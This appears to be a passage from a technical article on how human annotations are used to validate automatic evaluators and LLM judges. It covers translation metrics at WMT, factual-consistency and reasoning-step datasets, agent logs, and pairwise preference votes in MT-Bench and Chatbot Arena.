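The ranking also depends on how one averages the scores. Kanojia and colleagues entered a set of machine-made reference translations, which came 13th of 44 systems when scores were averaged over passages, but 20th when they were averaged within each document first. Translations that people had made by correcting machine output moved the other way, from eighth to second. The ranks change because a video transcript counts as one passage, while a software document can contain 37. Transcripts made up 20% of the judged passages in the machine-made set but 66% of its documents. The release doesn't state which average is official, so anyone who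 reports an evaluator's match with the 2026 ranking should say which one they used.

### How WMT compares evaluators with people

The 2025 campaign covered 16 language pairs, and results are available for a wide range of evaluators. Fourteen pairs were annotated with ESA and two, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, with MQM. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the annotators were professionals. The organizers picked difficult texts where they had enough to choose from and aimed for passages of about 100 words, much longer than the single sentences of earlier campaigns.

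At system level, WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gives an evaluator full credit for ranking two systems as people do, even if the two are practically tied. The soft version compares how sure the people and the evaluator are:

$$\text{SPA} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}\left|p^{\text{people}}_{ij} - p^{\text{evaluator}}_{ij}\right|$$

$N$ is the number of pairs of systems. Each $p$ is a p-value from a statistical test, close to 0 if system $i$ is clearly better than system $j$, 0.5 if the two are equally good, and close to 1 if $j$ is clearly better. Suppose people clearly prefer system A, with a p-value of 0.01. An evaluator that also rates A clearly higher, with a p-value of 0.03, scores 0.98 for this pair. One that rates A barely higher, with 0.45, scores 0.56, and one that rates B barely higher, with 0.55, scores 0.46. Under ordinary accuracy, these three evaluators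 would score 1, 1 and 0.

The two measures gave nearly the same scores in 2025, but the soft version separated the evaluators into 20 significantly different groups instead of 10.

At item level, WMT compares only translations of the same passage and gives credit for correct ties, as Deutsch and colleagues recommended. An evaluator that scores with many decimals would almost never produce a tie, so WMT counts small score differences as ties, using the threshold that gives each evaluator its highest accuracy. Suppose people score three translations 90, 90 and 50, and an evaluator scores them 81, 80 and 60. Without a threshold, the evaluator gets two of the three pairs right and misses the tie. If differences of up to one point count as ties, it gets all three right.

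Calibration can turn small differences into ties, but it can't separate translations that an evaluator scored the same. This matters for LLM judges, which often give round-number scores.

### LLM judges lead on systems but not on single passages

These are the averages for the 14 language pairs with a reference translation:

| Evaluator | What it uses | System level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
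| GPT-4.1 | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, based on OpenAI's o3 | Source, translation and reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Source and translation | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity in meaning to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Word sequences shared with the reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
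| Llama 4 Maverick | Source and translation | 0.730 | 0.176 |
| COMET-22, trained on human ratings | Source, translation and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM judges were best at ranking translation systems. On single passages, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than Sentinel-cand, which scores translations without using the source text and so can't measure whether they are correct. Lavie and colleagues call the strong results of the older formulas surprising and suggest several possible causes, including the harder and longer texts.

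Ties are probably another part of the explanation. Sentinel-src takes only the source as input, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score and is right only when people also gave a tie. Its 0.193 therefore implies that about 19% of the pairs were ties. An evaluator that never gave a tie and ordered each pair by a coin toss would get half of the untied pairs right and score about 0.40. Claude 4's system ranking shows that it can tell good translations from bad, but it scored below 0.40, probably because it gave many translations identical scores. Llama 4 Maverick's 0.176 is close to what a judge would get by scoring every pair as a tie. A developer using such a judge on single passages could ask it for finer scores or have it compare translations directly.

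The other likely cause of the gap is that the formulas at the top of the item-level ranking had a reference translation and the plain LLM judges did not. TASER, the evaluator based on o3, scored 0.549 with the reference and 0.499 without it, so the reference may explain much of the gap. On the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, an o3-based version of TASER had the highest item-level accuracy (0.528), and GPT-4.1 had 0.496.

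Reference translations help only if they are good. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues found the human reference among the top-ranked translations in only six of 15 language pairs. Lavie and colleagues found that the system-level scores of the overlap and similarity formulas were about 0.15 lower for language pairs with poor references than for those with good ones.

An automatic metric also becomes less reliable once developers tune their systems to score well on it. One system came first in WMT's automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably lower than the best systems. When Lavie and colleagues removed systems that might have been tuned on metrics, COMET-22's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. A metric that looks weak on the full data may be adequate for systems that weren't tuned on it.

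The LLM judges in this comparison are from 2025 or earlier. The WMT26 findings paper on evaluators, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues similarly found that open models with under 30 billion parameters correlated better with human judgments at the system level than older neural metrics did. Good system rankings therefore no longer require the largest commercial models.

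### Finding the error itself

WMT tests how well evaluators locate translation errors with an F1 score, which combines the share of marked text that is wrong with the share of wrong text that the evaluator marked. The score counts characters and gives half credit for a correctly located error with the wrong severity. Almaghout and colleagues report that the best evaluators in 2025, all based on language models, scored 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for a second human annotator.

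This gap is real, but language models are better at spotting errors than it suggests. Almaghout and colleagues had four models mark errors in the MQM data from 2023, and at least 80% of the character positions the models gave did not match the text they quoted. The researchers therefore located the errors by searching for the quoted text. After this correction, the models' character-level F1 against the human annotations was 27% to 39%, compared with 43% between two people. The data and scoring also differ from those of WMT 2025, so the correction can't account for the whole improvement.

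The models still had trouble with minor errors, where F1 was 33% between people but 12% to 17% between models and people. For major errors, the best models came within two points of the F1 between people. As translation systems improve, minor errors make up more of the difference between systems.

Missing marks in the human data can also make an evaluator look worse. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had three professional linguists annotate 600 English–Russian translations with RATE and used two of the annotations as the standard:

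| Annotator or evaluator | Share of the experts' errors found | Share of its own marks that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5% |
| Non-experts, translations side by side | 39.3% | 47.1% | 42.8% |
| Non-experts, one translation at a time | 31.8% | 46.4% | 37.7% |
| WMT annotators | 12.3% | 61.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4, one call | 51.5% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Three models combined | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1% |

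WMT's annotators found only about an eighth of the errors an expert marked. An evaluator scored against their marks therefore loses points for finding real errors they missed. When scored against the fuller expert annotations, the best evaluator did better than another expert, at about a twentieth of the cost. The researchers chose its instructions and models partly based on results on these same translations, so its lead may shrink on new ones. The evaluator also ranked pairs of translations less accurately than the expert when both used the MQM score (69% against 75%).

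The table also separates the effects of presentation and training, which the RATE study had mixed. Showing the translations side by side raised the non-experts' F1 by 5.1 points, and replacing the non-experts with an expert raised it by another 2.7. Presentation mattered no less than training here, at least for people who already spoke both languages well.

In 2026, WMT added a new test in which evaluators decide whether a passage contains any error at all. This judgment would be useful for publishing translations without a human check, but the labels may be unreliable. In the 2023 data, agreement between two people on which passages were free of errors had an F1 of only 10%. The passages were long, and people disagreed about whether a small flaw was an error.

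### When a machine marks the errors first

Annotators can find more errors when a program marks the translation first and they correct its marks. Almaghout and colleagues summarize two such studies from 2025. In one, led by Zouhar, annotators using ESA marked 1.6 errors per passage with AI help and 0.5 without it. They also agreed more with one another, and skipping passages in which the program marked no errors cut the cost by 24%. In the other, led by Parker Riley, annotators who revised automatic MQM marks caught errors they would otherwise have missed and needed up to 12% less time.

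Many of the extra marks are probably right, since the experts in the RATE study, who had no such help, also found far more errors than WMT's annotators did. But people who start from a program's marks may accept doubtful ones and overlook errors that it missed. An LLM judge that marks errors much as the program does will match the resulting labels better, which is also a risk with the AI-assisted summary datasets. Higher agreement between annotators is also weaker evidence of quality when they all started from the same marks.

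Skipping passages carries a greater risk, because nobody will see the errors in them. Kanojia and colleagues found a mistake of this kind when they used two automatic evaluators to choose the best of several machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. In about 145 cases, the chosen translation was in the wrong language, often fluent Russian instead of Kazakh or Armenian. If a filter built on the same evaluators had passed these translations as error-free, the dataset would have recorded them as good, and any evaluator that made the same mistake would have been scored as correct. People could annotate a random sample of passages from scratch, including some that the program would have skipped, to show how often this happens.

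## Right-or-wrong labels for factual consistency and reasoning

Annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a small flaw in a translation is an error, but they have less room for opinion when an article contradicts a statement or a calculation gives the wrong number. An annotator who accepts that statement or number has made a mistake, so a dataset's labels can be wrong.

Right-or-wrong labels don't guarantee agreement, though. In QAGS, which uses them for summaries, the three annotators reached an alpha of 0.49, the same as SummEval's crowdworkers did with ratings from 1 to 5.

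### Checking each sentence against the article

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) collected the labels in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* to test an evaluator, also called QAGS. The evaluator generates questions about a summary, answers each one once from the summary and once from the article, and compares the two answers.

The 474 summaries in QAGS come from two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Three crowdworkers judged each summary one sentence at a time, with the whole article in view, and briefly explained each decision. The task also included an exact copy of an article sentence and a corrupted mixture of two article sentences, and workers who got these wrong lost most of their pay. JUDGE-BENCH lists 953 QAGS items, so it probably counts sentences. Since XSum summaries are one sentence long, that would mean CNN/DailyMail summaries average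 about three.

Alpha was 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail but 0.34 on XSum. XSum uses the first sentence of each article as the reference summary and removes it from the article, so details such as a person's first name may appear only in the summary. Workers had so much trouble with this that Wang and colleagues put the sentence back in the article.

The instructions also told workers to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent. Some of the labels are therefore about grammar rather than facts.

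The QAGS evaluator's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the human scores on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap formula. On XSum, its correlation was only 0.17. In one mistake, the evaluator checked a summary of a story about mummified birds by asking where the birds were found. It got "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Both answers are right, but they share no words, so the evaluator counted them as a contradiction.

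LLM judges do much better. Five of the six main models that Bavaresco and colleagues tested came close to the upper bound on QAGS, so it is hard to tell from QAGS which of several good judges is best.

### True statements that the article does not contain

Suppose the article about the bridge closure doesn't give the bridge's age, and a summary correctly adds that it opened in 1932. Annotators should reject the summary if asked whether the article supports it, but accept it if asked whether it is true. The word "consistent" allows either answer, because the article doesn't contradict the date.

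Researchers call a contradiction of the source an intrinsic error and an unsupported addition an extrinsic one. Datasets differ in how they treat additions that are true. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine datasets of summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact. The nine include QAGS, SummEval's consistency ratings, and sets called FRANK, XSumFaith and CLIFF. Another is a set by Cao and colleagues that labels each name, number or other entity separately. Five of them show how much the schemes vary:

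| Dataset | Annotators | Possible answers | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 3 crowdworkers | Consistent or inconsistent | 0.51 and 0.34 |
| FRANK | 3 crowdworkers | Eight kinds of error, or none | 0.53 |
| XSumFaith | 3 trained annotators | Marked words, intrinsic or extrinsic | 0.80 |
| CLIFF | 2 experts | Intrinsic, extrinsic, world knowledge or correct | 0.45 and 0.35 |
| Cao and colleagues | 2 authors, 3 graduate students | Supported, intrinsic, unsupported and false, or unsupported and true | 0.81 |

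(Where there are two figures, they are for CNN/DailyMail and XSum.)

CLIFF and the dataset by Cao and colleagues both have a category for additions that are true, but annotator agreement is far higher in one than in the other. Evidently, neither a separate category nor expertise is enough to make annotators agree.

Tang and colleagues reduced all of these answers to "consistent" or "inconsistent". When they removed duplicates, they found 100 summaries to which two datasets had given opposite labels. Of these conflicts, 98 were between FRANK and XSumFaith. Unsupported additions may explain many of them, since XSum summaries often contain such additions. Tang and colleagues used their own judgment to choose the benchmark's label for each of the 100 summaries.

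### Errors by newer systems

AggreFact also groups the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of an evaluator's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. Guessing gives 50%. On CNN/DailyMail, most evaluators did worse on newer systems:

| Evaluator | Systems before the Transformer | Early Transformers | BART, PEGASUS and T5 |
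|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes or no | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

(The Transformer is the network design behind today's language models.)

The oldest group makes up 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries, so an average over all the summaries would put QAFactEval far ahead of QuestEval, even though QuestEval is slightly better on the newest group. On XSum, evaluators show no such steady decline from older to newer systems, and some did best on the newest.

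Most of these evaluators return a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off below which a summary counts as inconsistent. The best cut-offs were higher for CNN/DailyMail than for XSum, so a cut-off chosen for one may produce poor labels on the other, even with a good evaluator.

All the systems in AggreFact predate ChatGPT. *MiniCheck* (2024), by Tang, Laban and Durrett, introduced AggreFact's successor, LLM-AggreFact, which pools datasets that pair a statement, usually from a language model, with a document that may or may not support it. For *FaithBench* (2024), Bao, Li and colleagues had annotators label summaries by ten language models. The annotators could label an unsupported passage benign, questionable or unwanted, so harmless additions had their own label. The best automatic detectors were right only about half the time. This understates their general accuracy, because the researchers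 chose summaries on which detectors disagreed, so at least one detector had to be wrong on each.

### A right answer from a wrong step

Reasoning has no article to check against, but each step should follow from the problem and the steps before it. In an invented example, a train leaves at 9:40, arrives at 11:10 and covers 120 kilometres. A model has to find its average speed:

| Step | Solution | Correct? |
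|---|---|---|
| 0 | From 9:40 to 11:10 is 1 hour 30 minutes. | Yes |
| 1 | 1 hour 30 minutes is 1.3 hours. | No, it is 1.5 hours |
| 2 | 120 ÷ 1.3 = 80, so the speed is 80 km/h. | No, 120 ÷ 1.3 is about 92 |

The second mistake cancels the first, so the answer is right. The solution would therefore pass a check against an answer key, which is how the unrelated JudgeBench gets its labels, but it would be marked wrong in a dataset that labels each step.

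Such solutions can be common. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, gave five small open models 12 logic problems about coloured marbles in a box, five times each, for 300 answers. The paper reports how many answers were right, how many rested on sound reasoning, and the correlation between the two (0.45). Together these figures determine the counts:

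| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 55 | 91 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | 151 |

Of the 146 right answers, 62% came from unsound reasoning. With only "true" and "false" to choose from, a model can often guess right. A typical mistake was to overlook a "not" in the middle of a chain of deductions.

These are the "inferential strategies" labels in JUDGE-BENCH, for which Bavaresco and colleagues report a perfect alpha of 1.0. One might suspect that the annotators had settled their differences before anyone measured agreement, but Mondorf and Plank describe independent work. Two students with annotation experience studied examples, practised and discussed unclear points, and then labelled all 300 answers separately. Their kappa was 1.0 on soundness and 0.98 over all the labels. (For the smallest Llama 2 model, the paper should not give a kappa on soundness at all.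 None of its answers was sound, so chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.)

Perfect agreement is plausible here because each problem is short and comes up 25 times. It still doesn't prove that the labels are right. One problem in the paper has these premises:

- There is a pink marble if and only if there is an olive one.
- If there is an olive marble, there is a brown one.
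- There is either a brown marble or a black one, but not both.

The conclusion to test is that the box contains either a pink marble or a black one, but not both. Mondorf and Plank show two model answers that accept it, and call them partially correct because they prove only one of the two cases. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a box with only a brown marble satisfies all three premises and contains neither a pink marble nor a black one. The paper says that half of the 12 conclusions are valid, but only five are, so the answer key probably marks this one as valid by mistake. If both students followed the key, they gave the same wrong label to up to 25 final answers.

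GPT-4o's kappa with the soundness labels was 0.42, and the other five main models in JUDGE-BENCH scored between −0.02 and 0.40. Disagreement among annotators cannot explain these low scores here. Based on the counts above, a judge that ignored the reasoning and called every right answer sound would reach a kappa of 0.36, only slightly below GPT-4o's.

### Labels for kinds of reasoning error

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers a wider range of reasoning. Five experts judged step-by-step answers, mostly written by GPT-3, to questions from five collections. JUDGE-BENCH uses four of these: GSM8K (school mathematics), DROP (questions that require counting or comparing facts in a passage), e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and CosmosQA (everyday situations). The experts rated each answer as a whole and checked each step for problems. The scheme has nine types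 of error, including arithmetic mistakes, missing steps, repetition and contradictions between steps.

Spotting some of these errors depends on what the annotator knows. In one example, Shelley is from Virginia and is visiting "that city with that famous market where they throw the fish". GPT-3 had to say whether she would be near the Pacific Ocean that weekend. It answered no, reasoning that the market could be anywhere in the world. The market is in Seattle, but an annotator who didn't know that might find the step reasonable.

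LLM judges agreed with the experts most on mathematics. On the labels for whole answers, the only ones JUDGE-BENCH uses, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.59 for GSM8K, 0.29 for both DROP and e-SNLI, and 0.16 for CosmosQA. Judges can recompute a sum, but they may fill gaps in an everyday story differently from the annotators.

Golovneva and colleagues also tested evaluators on correct solutions into which they had inserted errors, such as a changed operation or a repeated step. Their own metrics reached correlations of up to 0.95 with these artificial errors in competition mathematics, but at most 0.64 with the experts' labels on GSM8K. Inserted errors are apparently easier to detect than those that models make. Even 0.64 overstates how well the metrics work, because it is the highest correlation that any of the 18 metrics reached on any of the nine error types.

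### PRM800K and its selected mistakes

The best-known step labels are in PRM800K, a dataset made to train a process reward model, an evaluator that scores each step of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions.

Annotators marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. In the instructions, a neutral step is correct and reasonable but doesn't bring the solution closer, and a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. In the main text, neutral is instead a label for ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones. Whether neutral steps counted as good or bad made little difference when the reward model was used as intended, to choose among solutions. Given 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a right answer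 for 78.2% of test problems if neutral steps counted as good and 77.4% if they counted as bad.

To qualify for the main phase, annotators had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to bias them towards one method. They stopped labeling a solution at its first negative step. In the train example, an annotator would mark step 0 positive and step 1 negative, and leave step 2 unlabeled.

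In that phase, which produced 95% of the labels, the researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. This is an efficient way to find the reward model's mistakes, but it means only 13% of the solutions end in a right answer. Cases like the train example are therefore rare, and an evaluator could do well on PRM800K and still miss them.

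### ProcessBench asks for the earliest error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains many more such cases. It has 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K and three harder collections, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half of the solutions have the right final answer. An evaluator must give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. The train solution would have the label 1.

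Only the first error counts because the steps after it are hard to label. If step 2 had read "120 ÷ 1.3 is about 92", the division would have been correct but the speed wrong, and annotators could have defended either label.

The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training and had passed an examination. They still hesitated over competition problems they weren't sure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded a solution if no three of the five annotators agreed.

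Filtering removed about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because the annotators could not agree on them. Among those that remained, the first three annotators had agreed on 96% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. They had agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions overall, and so on fewer than half of all the solutions they labelled, including the discarded ones. The filtering makes the published labels more trustworthy, but an evaluator's score on them is little evidence of how well it would judge the contested solutions.

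ProcessBench shows that solutions with a correct final answer are more likely to contain a wrong step when the problems are harder. The share that did was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from 2024 models, and stronger models may make fewer such errors on the same problems.

The measure is an F1 score, but not the one that WMT uses for marked translation errors. It combines $a_e$, the share of flawed solutions in which the evaluator names exactly the right step, with $a_c$, the share of error-free solutions that it passes:

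$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

An evaluator with 60% on flawed solutions and 90% on error-free ones scores 72%. One that passes everything scores 0, even though it is right about every error-free solution. Zheng and colleagues report these scores:

| Evaluator | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2% | 82.4% | 87.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0% | 61.3% | 71.5% |
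| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 53.5% | 61.9% |
| Reward model trained on PRM800K | 68.2% | 44.3% | 56.5% |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9% | 23.8% | 31.5% |

The two models trained to reason at length before answering, o1-mini and QwQ, scored highest. Math-Shepherd is a reward model trained without human step labels. Its developers estimated the quality of a step by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often it reached the right answer. If a model writes "1.3 hours" and still arrives at 80, that result would raise the wrong step's estimated quality.

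*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) suggests that human labels still help. Among reward models trained in the same way, one that learned from automatically estimated labels did very badly on ProcessBench. The model that did best in that comparison had additional large-scale step supervision.

### Agents' action logs

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a customer database. Its log also consists of steps, but a single step is often neither right nor wrong. An unnecessary search, for example, wastes time but may do no harm. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that researchers usually have to estimate an action's value from the outcome of the task.

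*PRO-Step* (2026) suggests that some kinds of steps are harder to judge than others. The researchers had one language model label the steps of agents that search for information, and compared its labels with a stronger model's. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added useful new information. The researchers also labelled 50 logs themselves and agreed with the first model on 84% of the steps.

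Logs also take a long time to annotate, about two hours each for SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reduced the work by asking people to check only the errors that an LLM judge had flagged. The logs come from τ-bench, where agents serve simulated shop customers, and DA-Code, where they analyze data. Three data scientists with over ten years' experience decided whether each flagged step contained an error and, if so, whether the judge had explained it properly. All three labelled the same 15 logs, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.78, then divided the rest among themselves, so most of the 1,131 flags have only one person's label.

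| Judge | Steps flagged | Real error, good explanation | Real error, poor explanation | No error | Share of flags on real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 148 | 68 | 32 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 250 | 112 | 68 | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 157 | 109 | 187 | 59% |

The last column shows precision, the share of a judge's flags that were correct. More reasoning effort clearly raised GPT-OSS's precision. Counsel can't be used to measure recall, the share of all errors that a judge found, because nobody looked for errors in steps that no judge flagged.

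Precision alone can favour a judge that misses many errors. Qwen3 comes first in the table, but it found 216 real errors, while GPT-OSS at high effort found 362 in the same tasks. If the logs contain 500 errors, their recall is 43% and 72%. If they contain 1,000, it is 22% and 36%. Counsel can be used to compare the two judges' recall, as Pisupati and colleagues note, but not to calculate it, because the total number of errors is unknown. A developer who needs a judge to catch dangerous actions would have to pay people to read at least some complete logs.

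The annotators also saw the whole log, while each judge saw only what had happened up to the step in question. Some flags may therefore have looked reasonable at the time but wrong in hindsight.

### When annotators cannot check the work

ProcessBench's annotators needed reference solutions for competition problems. A problem that nobody has solved has no reference solution, and few people may be able to follow a long new proof. Annotators can leave out such problems, which removes the hardest cases from the test, or accept an argument because it looks convincing. The second option is worse, because an evaluator that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct.

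Some newer datasets still rely on people to grade full proofs. The Open Proof Corpus (2025) has more than 5,000 human-graded proofs written by language models, and IMO-GradingBench (2025) has 1,000 human grades. Both are limited to problems that the graders understand, so they can't show whether an evaluator is reliable on research mathematics that is too hard for the graders to judge.

A proof checker can verify mathematics written in formal language even if no annotator understands the proof. If Lean, the most widely used checker, accepts a proof, the formal statement follows. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label the steps of proofs and then trains an evaluator on those labels. The evaluator takes only ordinary mathematical prose as input, so it can also judge proofs that nobody has formalized.

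People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original one. Lean may accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, or reject a valid step because it was translated badly. The annotator then judges whether one text is faithful to another, much as in QAGS, and must be able to read both.

Other fields have weaker automatic checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tests each step of a program against rules about the type of result it should return. A rule can confirm that a step returned a date, but not that the date is correct. Checks of final results can also fail. One DA-Code task asked for average purchase amounts without specifying how to round them, and the checking program marked an agent's answer of 400.75 wrong because the stored answer began 400.7475. Pisupati and colleagues guarded against such faults by dropping every task that two strong models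 failed more than half the time, which also removed tasks that were valid but hard.

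## Choices between two answers

Most requests to a chat assistant, such as a request for a travel blog post, have many good answers and no reference answer, so researchers usually show people two answers and ask which is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave another reason for collecting such preferences. The multiple-choice tests of the time hardly distinguished chat assistants from the raw models they were built from, although users strongly preferred the assistants.

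Annotators who compare two answers also don't have to decide what a 4 out of 5 means. If the generous and the strict annotator in the bridge article example had compared summaries instead of rating them, they would have disagreed only about ties.

A choice between two answers does not record how good either one is or why one was preferred. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two models were told that oranges cost more than apples but less than bananas, and were asked whether bananas cost the most. Both wrongly answered "false". GPT-4, acting as the judge, picked the second answer because it was clearer. In a dataset that records only choices, this verdict would look the same as one between a good answer and an excellent one.

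### Who voted in MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities. For one question, a model must write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all 80 questions, which gives 15 pairs of models and 1,200 pairs of conversations.

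Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on these pairs. Zheng and colleagues call them experts because they were more skilled than typical crowdworkers. But each voter got at least 20 randomly selected questions, so they could easily be judging a subject they didn't know.

When a voter's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. Voters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included something the voters had missed, but people may also accept an explanation because it is fluent.

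Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in May 2023, collects votes on answers to prompts that visitors write themselves. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform picks two models and shows the visitor their answers without naming them. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting.

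The fourth button, "both are bad", gives some information about absolute quality, but the recorded data may not keep it. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes Arena votes as having only three labels, A, B and tie, so "both are bad" apparently counts as a tie.

Arena's visitors have an advantage over MT-Bench's voters because they wrote the prompt and know what they wanted. But usually only one person votes on each pair of answers, so nobody can tell how often a second person would have agreed.

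Most Arena votes are not public. Zheng and colleagues released about 30,000 conversations with votes in 2023, and *Chatbot Arena* (2024) promised to release 100,000 votes. In December 2024, the largest public set that *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* found had 55,000. By April 2025, the platform had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Its operators published a set of about 140,000 later that year, less than 5% of that total. Anyone who validates an evaluator on public Arena data is therefore using a small sample that the operators selected, often with answers from models no longer in use.

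### How dropping ties raises agreement

The best-known result from this work is that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This figure leaves out ties. Zheng and colleagues also published the figures with ties included:

| Votes | Compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Share of comparisons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
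| MT-Bench, first question | Two people | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| MT-Bench, first question | GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 and a voter | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-3.5 and a voter | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Chatbot Arena | Claude v1 and a voter | 53% | 84% | 48% |

Some of the increase in agreement when ties are excluded is due to chance, because two judges choosing at random agree a third of the time with three options and half of the time with two. But the increase remains after correcting for this. Agreement between two people covers 45% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement when ties are included, and 62% when they are excluded.

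The rest comes from dropping the hardest cases, those where at least one person voted for a tie. The first row covers 721 comparisons between two people's votes, and they agreed in about 454. In 479 of the comparisons neither person voted for a tie, and they agreed in about 388. In the other 242, both people voted for a tie in only about 66 (27%). People mostly agreed on which answer was better when both saw a difference, but they often disagreed about whether there was one.

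A "tie" from an LLM judge can also mean that the judge contradicted itself. The researchers ran each judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. On pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude v1 only 24%.

Dropping ties removes many of a judge's failures from its score. Without ties, Claude v1 agrees with voters almost as often as GPT-4 does (84% versus 87%). But across all Arena comparisons, including ties, Claude v1 picked the same winner as the voter in about 40%, and GPT-4 in about 55%. An agreement figure that excludes ties means little unless it is reported with the share of comparisons that remain.

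GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. A judge that always sided with the majority would also agree with individual voters more often than they agree with one another, so GPT-4's higher rate doesn't show that it judged better than a person.

Agreement also depends on which models are compared. The six models in MT-Bench ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant. Excluding ties, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. A developer choosing between two similar models should expect agreement closer to 70%.

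### From votes to a ranking

Votes between pairs don't directly give a ranking, especially if some models have never met. Arena's operators have used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

The chance that one chatbot beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each chatbot has a 50% chance of winning, and a chatbot that leads by one point has a 73% chance. A program looks for the scores that make the actual votes most likely.

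Suppose that 18 people vote on three chatbots:

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 12 | 3 |
| A and C | – | – |

B won the highest share of its comparisons, 13 of 18 (72%) against A's 2 of 3 (67%). But most of B's wins were against C, the weakest of the three. Bradley–Terry scores take this into account. A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 4 to 1, so the odds of A beating C should be 8 to 1. If C's score is 0, B's is ln 4 = 1.39 and A's is ln 8 = 2.08. A therefore ranks first, and the model predicts it would beat C 89% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

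This ranking is fragile. If one of A's two supporters had voted for B, A's score would be 0.69 and B would be first.

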